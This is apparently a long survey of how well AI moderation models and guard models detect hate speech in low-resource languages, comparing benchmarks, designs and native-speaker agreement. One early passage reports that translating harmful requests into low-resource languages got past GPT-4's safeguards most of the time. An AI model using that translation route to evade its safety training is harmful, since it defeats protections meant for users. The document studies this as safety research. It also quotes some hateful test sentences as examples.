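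Azime and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 81.0 on tests in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. The gap was small when the model had to identify a text's topic (89.7 in English and 84.8 in the African languages) and much larger when it had to work out whether one sentence followed from another (88.5 and 67.5). Moderation needs both skills. Recognising that a post is about an ethnic group is like the first task, and working out whether it calls for an attack on that group is more like the second. A model could look competent in Hausa because it usually gets the topic right, even if it often misjudges what the post says.

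The same researchers grouped 58 African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in AI safety tests, and put 15 in the top group, including Swahili and Amharic. Luo, Kikuyu and a variety of Dinka, three of the languages in Bereket Tsegay's TikTok queue, are among the 33 in the third group. The ranking also depends on the number of speakers and whether a country has a national AI policy, so it is only a rough guide to how well models read each language.

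### Safety training and its gaps

After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further on examples of harmful requests and the right way to respond, most of them in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that this safety training doesn't carry over reliably to low-resource languages. In 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into such languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in well-resourced languages.

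Newer models don't all follow this pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between early 2024 and late 2025 on 315 prompts in ten languages, using 61 combinations of model and settings. Twenty-two of the combinations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

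To find out why a model fails in a given language, Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

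In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −1, the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. In Swahili, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the rate falls to 82% for a typical prompt and to 38% for a prompt with τ = 2. A Swahili average based mostly on typical prompts would barely reflect this failure.

In the study, 44% of the prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a gap larger than the general effect of the language, compared with between 17% and 27% in the other languages. The largest gaps were often in prompts about theft, property crime and weapons. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation, though it caused some of the extreme cases. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations, and judged that 12 contained something culturally foreign or came across differently in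 their language.

These tests measured whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not how well they label other people's posts. But moderation models probably have the same two kinds of weakness, which need different remedies. More Swahili text should help a model that reads Swahili poorly. A model that reads Swahili well but misses threats about cattle theft needs examples of those threats, and someone has to notice the problem first. The chatbots' answers also varied more between repeated runs in low-resource languages. If moderation models' answers do too, a user's appeal to the same model could succeed or fail by chance.

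### Four ways to build a moderation system

Developers can deal with the shortage of labelled posts in several ways. The last design in this table uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

| Design | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| General model with the written policy | A capable model and clear rules, but no labelled posts | Misreads the language or the rules, and costs more per post |
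| Guard model trained on translated English data | A large English dataset, a translation system and computing power for training | Misses harms that are absent from the English data |
| Translation followed by an English classifier | A good translation system and a good English classifier | Loses or adds abuse in translation |
| Small local classifier | Local posts, reliable labels and a good embedding model | Breaks down if the embedding model represents the language badly |

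### Giving a general model the policy

A general model can judge posts zero-shot, meaning it works from the platform's written rules without labelled examples. If the rules change, the platform edits the written rules instead of training a new model. Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also accept a written policy.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in African languages. The test started with questions that 155 experts from six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers from chatbots. The experts included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, and one of their questions was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote two conversations for each question, one in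 which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one.

Google Translate converted the policies and conversations into African languages. Native speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa each checked 20 examples, which the researchers used to set a minimum score for translation quality. After they removed the weaker translations, 2,307 test cases in ten languages remained. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of six models from 2025:

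| Model | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| Qwen (32B) | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 |
| CultureGuard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |

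CultureGuard and PolyGuard apply fixed categories of harm, while the other four models take the policy as input. The best models score nearly perfectly in English, but English scores are poor predictors of the scores in the rest of the table.

The conversations were written in pairs, which implies that about half of them break the rules. If so, a program that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 67. CultureGuard does no better than that when everything is in an African language, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard does worse.

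All four models given the policy did better when it stayed in English. This may be partly because the policies translated badly, since in several languages their translations had much lower quality scores than the conversations did. Whatever the reason, a platform can keep its rules in English and give the model the post in its original language. For Quechua, this would avoid the two rounds of translation that the human reviewers' rules went through.

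Results also varied between African languages. With the policy in English, some of the models misjudged 19% of the Swahili cases and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. The test uses tidy, machine-translated conversations with a chatbot, so scores could well be lower on slangy posts written by people.

### Training a guard model on translations

A developer with a large English dataset can translate it and train a guard model on the result. PolyGuard combines collected data with machine translations. Translation produces training examples in many languages without native-speaker annotators, but the examples still describe the harms that people discuss in English. A Kenyan insult with no English equivalent would not appear in data translated from English. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that translation also often loses local expressions and meanings that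 matter for judging safety.

Guard models can also learn to associate a language itself with harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard model, warns that this can happen when developers use other languages mainly to disguise attacks. If most of the Amharic in the training data is harmful, the model may treat Amharic script as a sign of harm, and Amharic speakers would then have too many harmless posts removed. Astroware therefore included both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages.

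CultureGuard's developers tried to avoid the problems of plain translation by adapting their examples to local cultures and having native speakers check them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this worked better than plain translation in tests in languages other than English. But CultureGuard was not trained on African languages, which may explain much of its decline in UbuntuGuard.

### Translating the post first

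A platform can translate each post into English and run an English classifier on it, instead of translating the training data. *Translate, then Detect*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this approach with classifying posts in the original language. Most of the systems it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results apply to an older generation of models.

The researchers measured how likely a system was to score a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one. By this measure, translating posts before classifying them beat ready-made classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers trained on similar posts in the same language in only three of seven. Translation also helped more in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems than in low-resource languages.

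The classifier can make the same mistakes as human reviewers who see only a machine translation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that translation can add abuse as well as hide it, and that errors are especially likely with dialect and mixed-language posts.

Another problem was that language models sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, refused less often after the researchers gave it extra training in translation. But the training improved detection mostly in well-resourced languages and could worsen it in low-resource ones.

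### A small classifier for Singapore

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built for Singlish (a local English that mixes in Chinese and Malay), Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. An OpenAI embedding model from January 2024 turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a very small network (3.2 megabytes) uses them to sort the text into categories of harm. GovTech can retrain the network in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

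GovTech still needed labelled training examples and used language models to produce them. Six people and six models first labelled the same texts. GovTech then left out one person at a time and tested statistically whether each model agreed with the remaining people about as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from late 2024 or early 2025, did best and were used to label the training data. Tan and colleagues threw out texts on which the models disagreed, which improved the scores but probably also removed many of the borderline cases that a moderator would find difficult.

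The final training set had 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for training on public English datasets alone.

On one Singaporean test, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil. It beat all seven other moderation systems in Singlish, but Google's Model Armor and Meta's Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil, at 73.4 and 73.0. LionGuard 2's training data contained almost no Tamil, so its classifier depended on what the embedding model had learned of the language.

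Adding machine-translated training data lowered the model's score on Tamil. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on the Tamil test, while one also trained on Malay and Tamil translations scored 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator, GPT-4o mini from 2024, often lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. Other guard models trained on translated data may have the same problem, although a better translator might avoid it.

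The choice of embedding model mattered even more. With the same network and training data, the Tamil score was 66.6 with OpenAI's embeddings, 56.4 with version 3 of Cohere's and 3.8 with version 4. The Singlish score fell only from 64.2 to 61.1 between the two Cohere versions, so a team that upgraded and tested only Singlish would hardly notice that its system had almost stopped working in Tamil.

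## Accuracy measured against native speakers

LionGuard 2's F1 score of 66.6 in Tamil is hard to judge without knowing how a Tamil speaker would score on the same posts. The model is poor if a typical speaker would score 95, but nearly as good as a person if speakers disagree so much that one of them would score only 70. Most studies don't make this comparison. They treat the labels as correct and measure the model against a perfect score, which an individual annotator wouldn't reach either.

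In the most direct comparison so far, from October 2026, open models from 2025 almost always did worse than one native speaker. The comparison included no large commercial models, which may well do better, but nobody seems to have published the same test of them in a low-resource language.

### Hateful posts and harmless lookalikes

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five moderation systems on HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which together cover eleven languages. Both are functional tests, sets of short constructed cases that each check one skill. For example, HateCheck includes "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". Only the first is hateful, so a system that judges them by the word "queer" alone will get one wrong.

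The comparison with native speakers used about 140 hateful statements in each language that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. It also used several hundred harmless cases that look like hate speech, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, negate a hateful statement, or swear for emphasis.

The simplest of the five systems was a 2018 list of offensive words. The others were an undated open toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025: PolyGuard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size).

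An annotator answers yes or no, while most of these systems give each case a score, so the researchers needed two measures that they could compare. For the systems that give scores, they used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random hateful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the annotators, they used balanced accuracy:

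balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

For a person who only answers yes or no, the two measures are equal. An annotator who flags 90% of the hateful cases and 20% of the harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Given one hateful and one harmless case drawn at random, the same annotator flags only the hateful one 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and gives both the same answer 26% of the time. If each tie counts as half, the other measure is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

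| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Individual annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

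In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the annotators, by 6 to 55 points on a 100-point scale. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French. They matched the annotators mainly because the annotators scored poorly against the test's labels, calling 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the shortfall was just within the margin of error.

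The English annotators scored 0.99 partly because the test's makers had kept only the cases on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. But even without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations were less accurate than the native speakers.

The comparison also favours the models, because AUC measures how well they rank cases across all thresholds, while a platform has to choose one. PolyGuard's AUC in English is 0.87, but at its normal threshold its balanced accuracy is 0.69, because it misses only 0.7% of the hateful cases but flags 60.7% of the harmless ones.

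### Arabic and romanised Hindi

The larger guard models did much better than the small one in most languages. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic and Hindi, the AUC barely changed and stayed close to chance, even though PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

Native speakers could judge the cases, scoring 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. In Hindi, the toxicity classifier scored 0.64, which is poor but better than any of the guard models.

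Qwen3Guard 8B missed 63% of the hateful cases in Arabic and 77% in Hindi, compared with 9% to 24% in the other languages. It also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language. If Alibaba published only false positive rates, the model would appear to treat Hindi speakers most fairly, even though it missed most of the abuse aimed at them.

In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones. It missed less than 6% in every other language except Hindi.

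Chance alone would produce some difference between the best and worst of eleven languages, particularly since each language's hateful cases came from only about 20 sentence templates. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the size of this difference by shuffling results between languages. If Qwen3Guard 8B performed equally well in every language, they would expect the share of hateful cases it missed to differ by 23.5 points between the best and worst languages. The actual difference was 68.6 points. Chance also affects other tables of results by language. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested it on 100 cases in each, its measured error rates in the best and worst languages would still differ by about 9 points on average.

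The study could understate the accuracy of the guard models, because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two other features of the study probably make the models look better than they are. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its cases in training. Also, none of the eleven languages is as low-resource as Kikuyu or Quechua, where the models would probably do worse.

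The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin runs it and Kingston advises it. Their conclusion that existing tools react to wording instead of behaviour suits a company that promises to detect behaviour. However, they didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for every case, so others can check the figures.

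All five systems are open and fairly small, which is a bigger problem for judging what platforms do now. Meta and others can use frontier models that probably have far more than 8 billion parameters, and this study gives no direct evidence about them.

### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best sources of evidence on languages that really are low-resource. It contains about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages, gathered mostly with lists of keywords. The usual crowdsourcing sites had no annotators for these languages, so the researchers recruited and trained native speakers and put another native speaker in charge of quality in each language. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the label.

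Most of the Hausa tweets collected with the keywords were neutral. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Hausa and several other languages, annotators therefore first picked out tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive.

The researchers then compared two ways of building a moderation system. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a small 2024 model that covers African languages, by training it further on thousands of the labelled tweets. They also prompted general models, of which GPT-4o (2024) was the best. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for nine of the 15 languages. GPT-4o's prompt included 20 labelled examples. Agreement is a version of kappa that assumes a person guessing at random would use each label equally often.

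| Language | Annotators' agreement | Fine-tuned model, all labels | GPT-4o, all labels | Fine-tuned model, hate only | GPT-4o, hate only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swahili | 0.55 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| Igbo | 0.80 | 88.3 | 76.9 | 91.2 | 75.4 |
| isiXhosa | 0.62 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Amharic | 0.63 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
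| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.68 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Yorùbá | 0.68 | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |

Across all 15 languages, these results average 74.3 for the small fine-tuned model and 68.0 for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model scored higher in 12 languages, but GPT-4o did better in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá, where the fine-tuned model had few examples of hate to learn from. Annotators labelled only 150 of the 4,879 Yorùbá tweets as hate, and the fine-tuned model almost never got that category right.

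Averaged over five wordings of the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 62.7 with no examples to 68.7 with five and 71.7 with 20. The gain was largest in Twi, a language of Ghana, where the score rose from 52.7 to 75.9. A platform with no dataset in a language could probably get much of this benefit by paying a native speaker to label examples for a day.

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. The study also doesn't report how well a single annotator would have scored against the majority, so it can't show whether either model came close to a person's score. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically. They want native or near-native speakers to stay involved because of the high risk of false positives.

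### Changing the annotator in the prompt

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tried to set a human standard for Bangla (Bengali). They collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students sorted the comments into six categories: offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. The researchers then had 17 models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, label the same comments.

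Each prompt assigned the model a persona, such as a female annotator of Bangla hate speech or one who was not female. The comment stayed the same, so the label should not have changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) changed its label 31% of the time when the persona changed from a journalist to a non-journalist. Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) changed less than 1% of its labels between the female and non-female personas.

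A platform would want the more stable model, since a post shouldn't come down because of an irrelevant word in the prompt. But a stable model can be consistently wrong. When prompted to answer as a female annotator, Qwen had an F1 score of only about 0.41. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 0.42 as a politician.

These scores probably understate how well the models found hate speech. The six categories overlap, and scores rose when the researchers removed some of them, especially "offensive". If a model labels a threat "offensive" and the students labeled it "violence", that counts as an error. A platform that bans both would still remove the threat, although the user might get the wrong explanation or penalty.

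Hasan and colleagues had 55 people label 100 of the comments and used their answers to set thresholds for what would count as human-like. To get the top mark for classification, a model needed an F1 score and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85 and could change no more than 5% of its labels when the identity changed. It also had to give reasons close to those people had written and cope with different wordings of the instructions. None of the 17 models qualified.

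A kappa of 0.85 is a very demanding standard for calling a model human-like. Agreement among AfriHate's trained native speakers was below 0.85 in all 15 languages, though that study used a different version of kappa. Many people might also fail this test.

More worryingly, the models' explanations looked good even when their labels were wrong. Most models' explanations scored above 94% for similarity in meaning to the human ones, though the researchers warn that such measures tend to give high scores to almost everything. Still, a supervisor who checked a model's decisions by reading its explanations could easily miss the mistakes.

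### What newer models can do

The best models of late 2026 are several generations ahead of those in the AfriHate and Bangla studies, and hate speech research has not kept up. The newest models in Kara-Isitt and colleagues' Urdu study, published in August 2026, were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1, from November 2025, which it ran on a representative sample of tweets. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a functional test for Southeast Asian languages, found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

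*NEPSEE* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, judging whether Nepali sentences are positive or negative. With three possible answers, two small models and three commercial ones all had macro-F1 scores of about 0.87 to 0.90. On a harder five-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, was clearly the best. But the test included only sentences on which two annotators had independently agreed, so it left out many of the difficult ones. A model can also recognise that a Nepali sentence is angry without knowing whether the person it insults belongs to a protected group.

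*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can replace one native speaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and 11 annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts on machine-translated conversations in several languages. Gemini agreed with the annotators 75.4% of the time overall. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 68.6% of the time in Bengali, 70.0% in Indonesian and 77.2% in Korean, so the model agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with one another.

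This result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly 80% of the verdicts were "yes", and two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 67% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.125 between the annotators in Bengali and 0.093 in Indonesian, so matching them isn't much of an achievement. The task also had nothing to do with hate speech.

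Even so, the best 2026 models are probably better at detecting Arabic and Hindi hate speech than the 2025 guard models. They might already match a native speaker in some low-resource languages. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by running them on HateCheck or AfriHate and comparing their labels with those of individual annotators.

### How often native speakers agree

Such a test would still have to deal with disagreement among the native speakers. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, examined the individual labels behind AfriHate and found that agreement varied widely between languages. All the annotators agreed on 80.9% of the Igbo tweets but on only 35.5% of the Somali ones. This is partly because each Somali tweet had four annotators and each Igbo tweet had three, and four people are less likely to be unanimous. But Cohen's kappa, which compares two people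 at a time, was also much lower in Somali, at 0.36 compared with 0.73 in Igbo.

These figures give a rough idea of how well a single annotator would do. When three annotators are not unanimous, at most two of them can match the final label. The average match is therefore at most:

u + (1 − u) × 2/3

For Igbo, all three annotators agreed on 80.9% of tweets, and two of the three matched the final label on the rest, so the average annotator matched it about 94% of the time (0.809 + 0.191 × 2/3). Somali had four annotators, and two or three of them matched the final label when they disagreed, so the average annotator matched it between 68% and 84% of the time. These figures overstate annotators' accuracy, because each annotator's vote helped decide the label.

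A model that was right about 80% of the Somali tweets might therefore be as good as a typical annotator, while a model with the same accuracy in Igbo would be clearly worse than one. Judged only by its distance from 100%, it would look equally good in both languages. (These are shares of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores in the AfriHate table.)

Some of the Somali labels are also less reliable than they appear. When four annotators split two against two, the dataset's makers gave priority to "hate", as they did in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Yorùbá. If two Somali speakers called a tweet hateful and two called it neutral, a model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong, even though half the annotators had given that answer.

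A majority vote can also overrule the person who understands a post best. Suppose three people label a joke about a small clan, and only the one who belongs to it recognises an old insult. The other two outvote that person and label the joke "neutral". Labels can also reflect annotators' prejudices. Sabadin and colleagues describe a study by Sap and colleagues (2022), which found that annotators with more racist views were less likely to judge language hostile to Black people as toxic.

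To keep more of this information, Belay and colleagues grouped annotators who tended to agree, trained a model to predict each group's label separately, and combined the predictions by voting. Across 13 hate speech datasets, including one in English, the best version averaged a macro-F1 score of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels.

The second figure includes a score of 21.0 in isiZulu. The same kind of model had scored above 80 in that language in AfriHate, so something probably went wrong in the training run. Without isiZulu, the averages are 72.6 and 64.6, which is still a useful gain. But the researchers scored both approaches against majority labels, so the results don't show whether the new model was better at reflecting minority views.

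Models seem to have the most trouble with posts that people disagree about. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) introduces a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, for which three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. It cites earlier research in which language models did well on offensive language when annotators were unanimous and worse when they disagreed. The models also tended to call ambiguous posts offensive, so a platform that relied on them would remove posts that many native speakers consider acceptable.

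Platforms already use software for the clear cases and send many of the doubtful ones to human reviewers. A test that excludes disagreements, as the Nepali one did, therefore omits much of the work a model would have to do to replace those reviewers.

### Who writes the tests

The posts in a test can be as questionable as the labels. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Of these, 27 measure safety, which includes detecting hate speech and refusing harmful requests. Only seven of the 27 focus mainly on low-resource languages.

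Native speakers wrote or supplied all the material for only eight of the 37 benchmarks. Another 25 combined sources such as native writing, translations and model-generated text. Translation can introduce serious errors. LinguaSafe, one of the benchmarks, reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a model adapted the text and people corrected it, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. When another team asked ChatGPT to translate unsafe material for a benchmark, it sometimes refused and sometimes made unsafe answers milder.

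A bad translation can raise or lower a model's score. The model may correctly judge a mistranslated threat to be harmless and be marked wrong. Or it may do well because the translation still sounds like English, then fail on posts that people in Dhaka write. Using text written by native speakers doesn't fully solve the problem, since about two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic test, came from Egypt. It is also expensive. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions, and professionals were paid between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt another test into 28 languages.

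Many tests also cover only one kind of failure. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks did not measure false positives at all, and only five measured them systematically. A model could do well on most of the other 22 while flagging a large share of ordinary posts. Eighteen of the 27 used only the standard written form of each language, so their scores are little guide to how well a model handles dialects or mixed speech.

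Comparing scores across languages can be misleading even when native speakers supply the posts. In a series of hate speech competitions that Mustafa and Wu discuss, the best system for Bodo, a language of northeastern India, had an F1 score of 0.85, while the best for English had 0.81, even though Bodo had by far the least data. But the Bodo annotators agreed with each other much more often (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, against 0.37 in English), and the Bodo posts were easier on average, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that software moderates Bodo better than English.

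The review's ratings are approximate. Mustafa rated all 37 benchmarks on a three-point scale, and Wu rated 12 of them again without seeing Mustafa's scores. They gave the same rating 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Agreement was particularly low on how well a benchmark covered dialects and mixed language, so the figure of 18 out of 27 could easily be off by a few. They then settled their differences by rereading the papers, and wrote clearer definitions.

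Some researchers now use a model to produce the answer key. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a test of Persian hate speech, uses reference labels from Google's Gemini, and two native speakers labelled a set of posts for comparison. This saves a lot of work in a language with few annotators. But another model's score on the test then measures how often its labels match Gemini's, and any mistakes in Persian that it shares with Gemini would count as correct answers.

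## Errors about local meaning and context

Different models are especially likely to make the same mistake when the right answer depends on something local people know but rarely write down. A model can translate every word of a post and still miss that one of them is an insult, or that the post refers to a recent attack. Some of these errors leave abuse up, and others take down posts by the people it targets.

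### What a reader needs to know

In Bangladesh, *upojati* (literally "sub-nation") is a slang term for Indigenous people. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Indigenous people find it offensive. A model that treats it as a neutral noun will leave insulting posts up, which is under-protection. Slang can also seem more hostile than it is. The Tagalog phrase *Tangina, ang hirap nun* means something like "Damn, that was hard". It contains a strong swear word but attacks nobody, so removing it would be over-removal.

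Implied hate contains no insult or threat whose wording a model could recognise. One Vietnamese sentence in *SEAHateCheck* means "I'd rather die than date" followed by the name of a group. It is hateful if the group is a religious minority, but native speakers pointed out that it isn't hateful if the group is children. Proverbs are difficult for the same reason. Someone could respond to a minority politician's election with only an old saying about foxes and henhouses. When models misjudge implied hate, they usually do so by failing to detect it.

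Over-removal is the more likely error with reclaimed words, which are slurs that the targeted group now uses for itself, such as "queer" in English. It is also a risk when people quote hate speech to condemn it. The Indonesian sentence *Ucapan kayak "[group] itu sampah" menyakitkan banget* means "Statements like '[group] are trash' are really hurtful", but a model may flag it based only on the quoted words.

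The groups that need protection differ between countries. Local experts consulted for *SEAHateCheck* listed vulnerable workers as a protected group in Thailand but in none of the other five countries they considered. A model with a standard list of race, religion and gender could miss abuse of these workers. A model can also protect a group that local people see no reason to protect. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Korean comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators", a term for people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule. Koreans don't consider the comment offensive, but two foreign students did because of the words "root out".

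Finally, a reader may need to know about an event to understand a comment. Another Korean comment expressed support for the two students who tracked and exposed the "Nth Room", a network of Telegram chatrooms for sharing sexual abuse videos. A model that recognised only the name of the crime might mistake the comment for praise of the crime and remove it. In Bangladesh, a Muslim user wrote that he had not become a believer to guard idols in temples, and that people should call him if the idols needed breaking. Someone who had never heard of the attacks on Hindus during the 2021 Durga Puja festival could take this for a tasteless joke and leave it up.

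### A test for four Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck*, published in March 2026, measures several of these errors in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It is based on the English HateCheck and, like it, mixes hateful sentences with similar but harmless ones. Its 22 functional tests in each language cover threats, slurs, implied insults and rhetorical questions, among other things.

Two experts in each country, with backgrounds in sociology and linguistics, used local laws to choose the protected groups. They included religion, ethnicity and gender in every country. They added people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and age in Thailand and Vietnam. The developers acknowledge that relying on law is a weakness, because legislation can take years to cover a group that has become a target.

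Translators then adapted 655 English sentence templates into each language with the help of language models, and the developers filled in the names of groups. Twelve native speakers, three per language, checked 16,415 of the resulting cases. The developers kept the 13,579 cases that all three speakers gave the intended label and that none of them found unnatural or unclear without more context. Agreement between the speakers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85, much higher than annotators usually reach on real posts.

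The sentences are short and clear, and the test leaves out disagreements, as the Nepali one did. It also has no reclaimed slurs, because the developers found none in these languages. Local usage still caused some problems. Indonesian annotators from Jakarta, but not those from Surabaya, thought the word *dan* ("and") was too formal for some sentences. Thai annotators found some of the slurs too mild to make a sentence hateful.

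### Scores by language

The researchers tested 12 models released between June 2024 and January 2025. Nine were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a definition of hate speech, a list of protected groups and one case at a time. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
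| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2 after extra training | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |

The paper's abstract gives Tagalog as the weakest language, but its introduction gives Vietnamese. On these figures, Vietnamese was the strongest on average and Tagalog the weakest. Tagalog was also the weakest for eight of the 12 models, including Pangea, whose developers had not trained it on Tagalog. But the four best models all did worst in Thai, so an average over a dozen models is a poor guide to which languages a platform's own model will do badly in.

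The same models varied even more on an earlier set of tests from Singapore. In Tamil, o3-mini scored 86.0 and the weakest model scored 54.9.

The last row of the table shows Gemma 2 after the researchers trained it on labelled social media posts, 5,000 in each of the four languages. It overtook o3-mini in Thai and Vietnamese, even though it is small enough to run on a single good graphics card. But Ministral, another small model, lost 10 points in Indonesian after the training, perhaps because fewer than a third of the Indonesian training posts were hateful.

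### Condemning hate is riskier than implying it

The results for individual tests are much more uneven than the overall scores. The next table gives the percentage of cases that two of the models judged correctly.

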